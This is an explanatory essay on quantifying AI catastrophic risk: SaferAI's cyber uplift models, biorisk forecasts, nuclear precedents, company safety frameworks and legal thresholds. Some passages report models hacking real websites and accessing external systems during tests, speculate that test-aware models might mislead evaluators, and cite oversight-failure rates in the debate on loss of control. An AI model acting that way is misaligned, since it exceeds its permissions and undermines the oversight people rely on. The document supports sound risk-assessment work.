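An expert reviewed each set of baseline figures. To test whether such reviews catch mistakes, SaferAI sent one reviewer twelve probabilities, including three it had falsified along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, and a number can seem reasonable to an expert and still be wrong.

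### From test scores to uplift

The fourth step is to choose tests of AI ability that might indicate how useful a system would be to attackers. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of real software flaws found through reward programmes. SaferAI ranked the tasks in each by difficulty and selected a few, ranging from easy to hard.

In the fifth step, experts estimate each factor assuming that a given task is the hardest one an AI system can reliably solve. For example, they might estimate how many groups would attempt these attacks if AI could solve only the easiest task, then if it could also solve the next one, and so on. About five such estimates give a curve relating test scores to the number of groups. When a company releases a new model, anyone can use its score to read the estimate off the curve without consulting the experts again.

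The curve's accuracy depends on how closely the test relates to the crime. Murray and colleagues link the size of ransoms to Cybench because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but they acknowledge that ransoms probably have little to do with either test. An AI system's ability to deceive people matters in several scenarios, but they found no suitable test of it. The ranking of tasks by difficulty is also imperfect, because an AI system may solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

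SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts to make these estimates, and nine accepted. For the ransomware scenario, each had to estimate ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each of the 50 combinations, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those limits. They then discussed their answers in a workshop led by superforecasters and went through the estimates a second time.

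The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while guesses about quantities have no upper limit. Some answers also suggest that the task was too long or confusing. One expert's estimate for a factor with AI help was a third of the baseline value, which the expert had apparently overlooked. Another gave the same estimate for a factor at every level of AI ability.

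### One language model as five experts

A full round of human estimates takes weeks or months, so SaferAI completed one only for the small-company ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 make estimates in the roles of five experts with invented careers, including a former intelligence analyst and a malware researcher. A human expert then checked all the model's estimates for implausible ones.

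The model also made estimates for the ransomware scenario, which can be compared with the human experts'. Its probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and such differences compound. If a panel halves each of its estimates for attackers, attempts and damage, the total falls to an eighth. In some cases, the human experts estimated an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated panel's.

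Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Nobody has measured the true uplift, so the human experts may instead have overestimated it. In earlier tests, the language model's estimates closely matched those of one group of human experts but differed from those of another. The five simulated experts also disagreed less than the nine real ones, but that isn't a reason to trust them more, because one model playing five people may lack variety.

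In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated harm was higher with the best AI systems of October 2025 than with no AI. It was lower in the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by a leading state. The simulated experts suggested that AI tools might mislead or slow down skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found that these two estimates were lower partly because the language model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had.

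A narrower range can lower an average even when the best guess goes up. The simulation uses a standard formula that adds the lowest value, four times the best guess, and the highest value, then divides by six. Suppose the baseline number of attackers has a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 40, which gives an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert's best guess is that AI will raise the number to 11, with limits of 6 and 16, the model's average falls to 11.

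The main source of uplift varies across the nine scenarios. In some, AI mainly brings in more attackers, while in others it mainly makes attacks succeed more often or do more damage. The number of attempts per attacker is never the most important factor. AI does not consistently help amateurs more than professionals, or the reverse, although the largest increase for the AI of 2025 is in email fraud by amateurs. These comparisons rest almost entirely on the simulated panel. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions and consider them more useful for setting priorities.

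### What the simulation covers

The sixth step is to combine the ranges. A computer picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values and records the result. It repeats this many times, choosing each expert equally often. The table gives the results of 100,000 repetitions for the ransomware scenario, using the simulated experts.

| AI available to attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
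|---|---|---|---|
| Best systems of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest test tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The $103 million estimated with AI and the $102 million estimated without it were calculated differently, so their closeness doesn't mean that AI adds nothing. The $102 million is a product of best guesses, while the $103 million is the peak of a lopsided distribution whose average is much higher. If we put the baseline ranges into the formula for averages, treating their ends as firm limits, the baseline comes to about $160 million. Comparing a best guess from one calculation with an average from the other could therefore show a large uplift or none at all.

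The upper end of the first row's interval is about 200 times its lower end, but the interval covers only the experts' uncertainty about the average yearly harm. It doesn't show how much the harm might vary from one year to the next. An average of $102 million could come from 128 attacks a year that each do $0.8 million of damage, or from a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a single attack that does $102 billion of damage. That single attack would count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, which set its threshold at $100 billion.

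An average includes rare disasters in principle, but Murray and colleagues think people find it hard to allow for extreme events when they estimate one, so the method probably understates the total risk wherever a few events cause most of the damage. They recommend modelling those events separately. Until someone does, the results can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe.

Other uncertainties lie outside the model. Murray and colleagues assume that defenders don't respond to AI with better defences and that attackers can use AI systems without restrictions, which both push the estimates up. They also assume that an attack does no damage unless every step succeeds, and they leave out new kinds of attack, which both push the estimates down. And they don't link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although better odds would presumably attract more criminals. (Carlsmith's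 six steps raise the same problem of correlation.) The interval would be just as wide if all of these assumptions were wrong.

### An epidemic with 100,000 deaths

Ransomware attacks have left a long record, but there is much less data on epidemics that people start deliberately. In *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) built a simple model from historical cases, expert judgement and comparisons with similar events. Righetti supposes that AI enables an extra ten in every hundred science graduates to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. Under these assumptions, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%.

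That adds about 12,000 expected deaths a year. Dividing this by the increase of 0.85 percentage points gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Righetti equates the 12,000 deaths with about $100 billion, which implies about $8 million per death. At the $2.2 million per death that the Forecasting Research Institute uses on its AIRO dashboard, the total would be about $26 billion.

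In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute estimated the risk more directly by asking 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters how likely people were to cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a median expert baseline of 0.3% a year. The estimate rises to 1.5% if language models reach certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. If the annual risk stayed constant for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the baseline rate and about 14% at the higher rate.

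The median expert did not expect language models to match the virologists until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested existing models, they found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025.

The experts' estimate may not now be 1.5%. An expert who expected the result after 2030 may have imagined a world in which AI was also much better at everything else. When a model passes years early, that expert might decide that AI is more dangerous than they thought, or that the test is a poorer guide to danger. The institute would have to ask the experts again to find out. The result does show that the experts had badly misjudged AI progress, as both groups had in the 2022 tournament, and that the higher estimate deserved attention immediately, not only in the 2030s.

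The experts' median estimate fell from 1.5% to 0.4% when they assumed that suppliers of synthetic DNA must screen their orders and that companies keep capable models under their own control, with protections against misuse. By this estimate, the two measures together would remove almost all of the added risk. That depends on dangerous abilities staying behind the companies' protections. SaferAI assumed the opposite in its cyber models, where attackers have full access, so comparisons of the two kinds of estimate need to account for this.

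The 1.5% measures a very different risk from the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050. LEAP's threshold for a catastrophe is about 8,000 times higher than the 100,000 deaths used here. The 1.5% is also an annual risk, while the 2% is cumulative.

### The reactor study and its error bounds

SaferAI's researchers think nuclear power became safer by replacing general descriptions of risk with numbers. One of the industry's most important early attempts to do this also shows why intervals need to be read carefully. According to ANS's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, Stephen Hanauer of the US Atomic Energy Commission met Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering, in March 1972 to discuss how to estimate the chance of a major reactor accident. Rasmussen proposed identifying the many chains of component failures that could cause one, estimating the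 probability of each chain and adding the probabilities up. Hanauer was persuaded but uneasy about attempting it so soon.

The Reactor Safety Study (1975) was the first large study of its kind, and it gave error bounds for its accident probabilities. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later asked a group under the physicist Harold Lewis to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not determine whether the probabilities were too high or too low. But according to an NRC summary, they believed the error bounds were in general greatly understated. They also criticised the study for being so unclear that reviewers struggled to follow its reasoning.

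These findings are compatible, because one can know that a range is too narrow without knowing where the truth lies. If the data on a component are poor and an analyst had to guess how often it fails, the range should be wide, whatever the true rate is. In an interview on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said his group had no reason to think the study had overstated or understated the risk, but was sure that it had "greatly understated the uncertainty". He also said the group had commended the method.

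In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, the part most people had read, and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall accident risk reliable, though it did not give up on the method. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators misread the situation. Although the study's total was unreliable, its breakdown of causes proved useful because it had drawn attention to small leaks and human error, and this helped revive interest in the study.

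Science Applications' *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* compared the Lewis review of the study with earlier reviews by the electricity industry's research institute. It concluded that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high, and that its error bars were 13 times too small. Science Applications therefore considered reactors safer than the study did, but agreed with Lewis that the study understated its uncertainty.

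Reactor analysts had some advantages over people who model AI risk. They knew what a reactor was made of and had records of how often many of its parts failed. An AI system can do an enormous range of things, and attackers may use it in ways that nobody has listed. If the reactor analysts' error bounds were still much too narrow, we should expect SaferAI's intervals to be much too narrow as well.

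### Open problems and the case for explicit factors

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts to describe the problems the field has yet to solve. Malcolm Murray and three of his SaferAI colleagues co-wrote the paper, so it is partly a criticism of SaferAI's own work.

Most models treat their factors as independent, which is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one part of an attack is likely to be good at others. Modelling the correlations quickly becomes difficult as factors are added, because five factors form ten pairs that might be correlated and ten factors form 45. Each correlation would also need an estimate, and these estimates could add more uncertainty than they remove.

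A model with many small steps looks precise, but its result may depend heavily on guesses if there is little evidence for each step. Using fewer steps hides more of the reasoning but may make the model more stable. Workshop participants doubted that the available data justify very complicated models.

Any set of scenarios also covers only part of the risk. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current models may therefore give lower bounds on the risk. A company can use a lower bound to help choose between two safeguards, but not to show that a system is safe enough, because the danger may come from a scenario nobody modelled.

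Most models also describe a fixed moment, while attackers and defenders keep adapting to each other. Jackson and other researchers have instead proposed a network of causes that includes defences as well as the abilities of AI. This helps, but each yes-or-no cause added doubles the number of estimates needed. For an outcome that depends on ten such causes, someone has to supply 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination. Standard networks of this kind also can't represent the cycle in which a new defence leads to a new attack and then to another defence.

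The baseline will also become harder to establish, because as criminals use AI for more of their ordinary work, there will be fewer attacks without it to compare with. Simulated experts are another difficulty, because the language models making the estimates resemble the systems being assessed. A model that can tell when it is being tested might even give misleading answers about the dangers of models like itself. Jackson and colleagues still don't rule out simulated experts, because human experts are scarce, but they call for much better checks.

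The hardest problem is validation, because there has been no AI catastrophe to test a model against, and the models are meant to help prevent the first one. The workshop's participants suggested checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give novices a hacking task with and without AI help, and compare the difference in their results with the experts' estimate for that step. They could also build several models on different assumptions. Even if the models gave different estimates of the total damage, the same safeguard might prevent most of it in all of them.

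Participants also wanted modellers to record every assumption, the evidence for it and their confidence in it. When a new AI system or kind of attack appeared, the modellers would revise the assumptions it affected. SaferAI makes a similar argument for publishing such uncertain numbers. Critics can dispute one number and see how much it matters. For example, if better data showed that 5% of the ransomware attempts succeed, not 6.4%, the baseline would fall from $102 million to $80 million, and nobody would need to reconsider the other factors.

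Murray and colleagues add that a numerical forecast can be visibly wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage hardly changes, the modelers have to find out why, whereas a prediction that damage will rise "significantly" can be reconciled with almost any outcome. Murray and colleagues expect one such test to be practical, because they predict that once AI systems can solve nearly all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per group will rise substantially, enough for companies that monitor cybercrime to notice.

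The test may be inconclusive, because criminals rarely reveal how many of their attempts fail, and AI abilities and criminal methods are changing at the same time. The simulated experts' most likely number of attempts per group rises only from 200 without AI to about 250 with an AI system that can solve the hardest tasks, though the human experts may have expected more. The range around the 250 is 72 to 712, so counts of 100 and 600 attempts would both fit the forecast.

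## Company safety frameworks and the law: where numbers are used and where they are absent

SaferAI's researchers want to turn an AI system's test score into an estimate of expected harm. The companies that build the most capable systems also test them, but they link the scores to safeguards they promise to apply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework that names dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a system has them. None of the three frameworks (Anthropic's of July 2026, OpenAI's of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's of September 2025) specifies how probable a catastrophe would have to be before the company stopped.

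Company safety frameworks set their limits as capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer promises stronger safeguards. An example is "The system must not be able to guide a science graduate through making a pathogen," which a company can check with an experiment. A risk threshold would instead set the maximum acceptable likelihood and severity of harm, such as "The system must not add more than 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people." To check that, a company would also have to estimate how many people would try to cause an epidemic, how often they would succeed and how many others would die.

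### What the frameworks count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines its four thresholds mostly in words. One applies to AI that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another applies to AI that could replace the rare specialists needed to invent new weapons of this kind, with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A third applies to AI that could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

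Only the threshold for automated research depends on measured quantities. AI crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. In Anthropic's example of doubling, the computing power developers use and the efficiency with which they use it each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed fits two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

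Beyond each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For weapons, the argument should show that attackers won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. A risk threshold would replace "significantly" with a figure. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and declines to define it by a number of deaths.

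The first version of Anthropic's policy was stricter in form. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It argues that if one careful company stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

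This makes it more important to know whose risk a rating describes. If five companies together created a 5% risk of catastrophe, and any one of them could lower it by only 0.2 percentage points by stopping, each could truthfully call its contribution small, and most of the 5% would not be attributed to any company. Anthropic's policy partly guards against this. The company promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, and its board and an independent trust must approve any decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors.

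The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework puts figures on severity, covering harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A system with "High" capability could make existing routes to such harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. OpenAI promises safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, but gives no probability that would count as sufficient. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules in August, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test. The company also paused its largest planned training run of one kind, so a company can evidently act on a bad test without first agreeing on a probability.

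In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, with a much lower threshold, to show how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the new framework defines systemic risk as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* acknowledges that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently, but someone who reads that OpenAI considers a "catastrophic risk" under control still has to find out which definition applies.

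The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to using the language of a risk threshold. Several of its "critical capability levels" concern AI that gives attackers enough help to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so applying this wording seems to require a number for each, but the framework gives neither.

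### Ratings in words

Anthropic also publishes reports on the risks its models pose. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced that these reports would "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The first, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), rates four dangers in words. Anthropic judged the risk from automated research "very low", and the risks from sabotage by AI and from known types of chemical and biological weapon "very low but not negligible". It judged the risk from new types of weapon low "but with substantial uncertainty".

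The sabotage rating has the longest history. Anthropic first gave one in a pilot report (2025) and updated it in April 2026 for a new model, Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports the latest change. Anthropic uses Model 2 only internally.

| Date of report | Main models covered | Risk of sabotage or similar misalignment |
|---|---|---|
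| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Low |

The risk rose at least twice in ten months, but the labels "very low" and "low" don't show by how much. It rose tenfold if they mean 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, but only doubled, from a much higher starting point, if they mean 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and would be inclined to choose "medium" for the same evidence.

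People are bad at noticing this kind of disagreement. In 1951, Sherman Kent of the CIA asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all approved the phrase, but their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%.

Anthropic's February report contains one relevant percentage, in a footnote. The company was prioritizing kinds of sabotage that could greatly increase the likelihood of a global catastrophe, for example by at least 50% in relative terms. The footnote doesn't give the starting likelihood, so the increase could be from 2% to 3% or from 0.002% to 0.003%, and readers can't tell how large the danger is.

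The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a more mathematical structure. It divides the risk from misaligned AI into several types and treats each as a product of three factors: the probability that the misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This resembles Carlsmith's method, but with words instead of percentages. For example, Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, widespread misalignment that nobody has noticed, and "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if they had one.

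Verbal estimates can't be multiplied the way numbers can. If "very unlikely" means between 1% and 5%, and "somewhat likely" means that between 25% and 45% of the harm would get through, the product lies between 0.25% and 2.25%, a ninefold range before anyone has estimated the harm. Carlsmith's readers could change one of his numbers and recalculate the total, but a reader who disagrees with "somewhat likely" can't tell whether the overall rating should change from "low" to "medium".

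Anthropic's final rating also combines its estimate of the risk with its uncertainty about that estimate, which a number and a range would show separately. According to thezvi, Anthropic thought its evidence probably still supported "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain, in part due to recent cybersecurity incidents. In one series of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites on three occasions, and Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records. The late discovery matters because much of the case for low risk relies on the company noticing bad behaviour.

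The weapons rating changed for a similar reason. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic had overlooked in the automated filters meant to block dangerous requests. Anthropic then changed its February rating for known types of weapon from "very low" to "low". It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but if the original report had estimated the risk with and without the filters, readers could have worked out how much the gap mattered.

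### From a test score to a verdict

Anthropic's August assessment of automated research relied on judgement even though the test results were exact. One test, CoBench, gives models technical problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how many of the causes the models identify correctly. Model 2 scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its researchers would score about 85%, so it took the result as evidence that Model 2 could not replace them.

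| Step | Figure | Judgement without a figure |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model | 62.8% | How well past problems represent research as a whole |
| Compare it with staff | 85% | Whether a model at that score could do the entire job |
| Measure the speed of progress | Twice the normal rate | How fast progress would have been without AI, and how much AI added |
| Decide what faster progress would lead to | None | How likely it is to cause a catastrophe |
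| Allow for safeguards | None | How much of the danger they remove |
| Give a verdict | None | What "low" means |

The first judgement is difficult. Anthropic left out problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve, so Model 2's score of 62.8% doesn't mean it fails on 37.2% of all such problems. Anthropic also tests only finding causes, which is one part of what researchers do. thezvi accepts that Claude can't yet replace the whole research staff but considers 62.8% remarkably high.

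The figures stop at the fourth step, where the argument moves from ability to danger. Anthropic writes of this threat that "we do not have consensus on a specific likelihood". It calls the doubling of progress a "risk threshold", but by the usual definition this is a capability threshold, because it is not defined by the likelihood or severity of any harm.

Anthropic regards a doubling of the rate of progress as an early warning. It most fears a gain of between a thousand and ten billion times in a single year. At the ninefold yearly gain in its own example, that range equals about 3.1 to 10.5 normal years of progress in one year, while the warning comes at two. The warning might not be very early at the lower end of the range, especially if it takes months to establish that progress has doubled.

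The evaluation organisation METR has reviewed both of Anthropic's assessments. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the February report did not adequately support its rating of "very low". Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August verdict that catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

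People often prefer capability thresholds because they seem easier to check than probabilities. Here the two organisations agreed on the risk rating but not on whether the models were clearly below the threshold. Anthropic had admitted in February that ruling out that a model had reached an earlier version of this threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Anthropic's policy guarantees a full external review only if a model crosses this threshold and the public report omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. METR's reviews went beyond what the policy required, but readers can't check all of METR's reasoning either. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of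 the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. It adds that much of this evidence could be interpreted in more than one way.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic made no cuts to their review of its misalignment assessment, although it could have vetoed publication. But they relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so they could test the company's reasoning better than its facts.

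### Choosing the limit first

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a way to combine the two kinds of threshold. They consider risk thresholds more principled, because harm is what people care about, but harder to evaluate reliably. They recommend that companies first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which abilities would push the risk above that limit, and make everyday decisions mainly by testing for those abilities. They think regulators have the most legitimate claim to set the limit.

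The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey on biological risk illustrates how a company could derive a capability threshold from a numeric risk limit. Its median estimates for a human-caused epidemic were 0.3% a year at baseline, 1.5% if AI matched a team of virologists on a virology test, and 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. Suppose a regulator let AI add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual risk. A model that matched the virologists would add 1.2 points without the safeguards and exceed the limit. With both safeguards, it would add 0.1 points and just meet it. The company could then adopt the virology test as its capability threshold and the two safeguards as its response, without estimating the risk again for every model.

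The experts' numbers in this example are rough, and a model that exactly meets the limit on a median estimate may well exceed it in reality. But critics could argue separately that 0.1 points is too generous or that the safeguards are weaker than the experts think. With only a capability threshold, nobody can tell whether a company has set a strict limit and trusts its safeguards, or has set a loose limit.

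Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and his colleagues want developers to calculate the probability of losing control of a very powerful AI system. They call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, Compton would have stopped work on the atomic bomb if the chance of it destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. (Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted that they had shown such an event to be impossible, not just improbable.)

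*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues, studies games in which weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones. It estimates that if the stronger side were 400 points ahead on a scale like the one for chess ratings, supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% of the time in three other games. Tegmark has put the Compton constant for a race to build AGI above 90%, or about 300,000 times Compton's limit.

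To get that figure from the games, someone has to assume how far ahead of its supervisors a real system would be, that supervising it would resemble one of the games, that people would have no better protection and would use the system anyway, and that a single failure would be permanent. The chance of failure ranges from 48% to 91% depending on the game. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If each new generation of AI had only a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of ten generations escaped would be nearly 10%.

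The calculation can still be useful. Tegmark argues that companies should have to show their working instead of saying that they feel confident. A company that thought an estimate of 90% was absurd would have to explain which assumption it rejected. But the result would still depend on its assumptions, and developers who wanted a low number could get one by assuming a smaller gap.

### Limits for aircraft and reactors

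Other industries do state how much risk is acceptable. Aviation also uses verbal ratings, but engineers can look up the numbers they stand for. Regulators in the US and Europe require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable", which they interpret as about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on past accidents. Airliners had suffered about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faulty systems had caused roughly a tenth of them, or one per ten million hours. The regulators assumed that an aircraft had about a hundred possible failures of this kind and divided the total equally among them, which gave about one in a billion for each.

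The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. For the country's roughly 95 reactors, that would allow about one such accident a century. The commission adopted its first numerical safety goals in 1986, seven years after it stopped relying on the Reactor Safety Study's estimate of overall accident risk. It evidently thought it should state an acceptable level of risk despite doubts about measuring that risk.

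In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, which averages about 1 in 20,000 a year. That is half the yearly rate that regulators tolerate for core damage at one reactor, an accident that might kill nobody. The AI experts' 3% averages about 1 in 2,600 a year, nearly four times the reactor rate. By the standards of nuclear engineering, even the superforecasters' estimate, which people usually cite as reassuring, would be far too high for human extinction.

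AI developers can't simply copy these limits, because they have no comparable records of accidents and failures. Without such records, it is hard to show that an AI system meets a limit, but developers can still say what the limit should be.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain dangers, such as expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess such risks. The law gives figures only for severity and doesn't specify how probable a risk must be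 to count as "material."

The California law's threshold for deaths is almost the same as that of the smaller event in the June 2026 LEAP survey, which the median expert gave a 62% chance of happening by 2050. LEAP's financial threshold of $100 billion is a hundred times higher than California's, but LEAP counted any AI system and any kind of incident. Even with these differences, a catastrophe in roughly the Californian sense may be more likely than not by mid-century. Anthropic can still consistently call catastrophic risk from its present models "low", because it uses "catastrophic" for something far worse and is not forecasting what later models will do.

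The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes further on likelihood. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of harm from each systemic risk, but they don't have to use numbers. They may express the result as a percentage range and an amount of damage, as a position on a grid such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or as a single word such as "moderate".

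The code also lets each company decide how much risk is acceptable. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, normally based on what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model has not reached. They must explain why their criteria keep risk acceptable, allow a safety margin, and hold back any model that doesn't meet the criteria. This makes capability thresholds part of the regulatory system and leaves estimates of risk optional.

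| Source of the limit | Harm it concerns | Highest acceptable likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Existential threats or global destabilisation | Not stated |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Not stated |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion | Not stated |
| EU code | Systemic risks, including weapons and loss of control | Set by each company |
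| Airliner certification | Loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion per flight hour, for each type of failure |
| US nuclear benchmark | Severe core damage | 1 in 10,000 per reactor a year |

### Honest ignorance or hidden risk

Critics sometimes underrate the case for leaving out numbers. Anthropic's staff could not agree on how likely the automation of research was, and an average of their guesses might have hidden the disagreement. Readers would probably have quoted the average without its caveats, as happened with the Delphi study's 10%. The Reactor Safety Study showed that even careful engineers can greatly understate their uncertainty. A company also has an obvious interest in a low figure, and a precise figure could make a guess look like a measurement.

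These are good reasons to give a wide range, but not to omit a figure. An estimate of "somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50" shows how uncertain the estimate is and still gives the reader more information than "low" does. A company whose staff disagree could publish the spread of their answers. Verbal ratings don't prevent misplaced confidence, because journalists repeat "low" as readily as they would repeat a percentage.

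The argument that words hide how much risk a company is accepting is strongest when the company weighs risks against benefits. In February, Anthropic concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test". Any given benefit can justify only so much risk, so this conclusion depends on the true risk being below some limit. Anthropic might think the benefits would justify a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, or only a 1 in a million chance. People who share its view of the evidence could disagree strongly about which is acceptable, and they can't tell from the word "low" whether they do.

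That doesn't show that anyone is concealing a number, because nobody at the company may well have chosen one. This would be a different problem, since a limit nobody has set can move without anyone noticing. thezvi expects companies to revise or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. This flexibility may lead to sensible decisions, but it means outsiders have to trust the people making them.

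In November 2026, Anthropic activated part of its scaling policy, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November so that safety measures could keep up with development. The July version of the policy does not specify a level of risk that would require such a pause or allow it to end.

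## The "more than 10%" statement of September 2026 and the dispute over using such numbers

Anthropic's August 2026 report described the risk from its models in words, but on 8 September Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, gave a number for a related risk. He was replying to Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon had just announced his resignation on X, where he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views and that Hubinger's support made the warning far more explosive.

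### What Hubinger specified

Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* gives the fullest text of the reply. Hubinger specified the event, the death of all humans, and a deadline, which works out to about September 2036. He made clear that the estimate was his own. He agreed with Anthropic's report that the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones.

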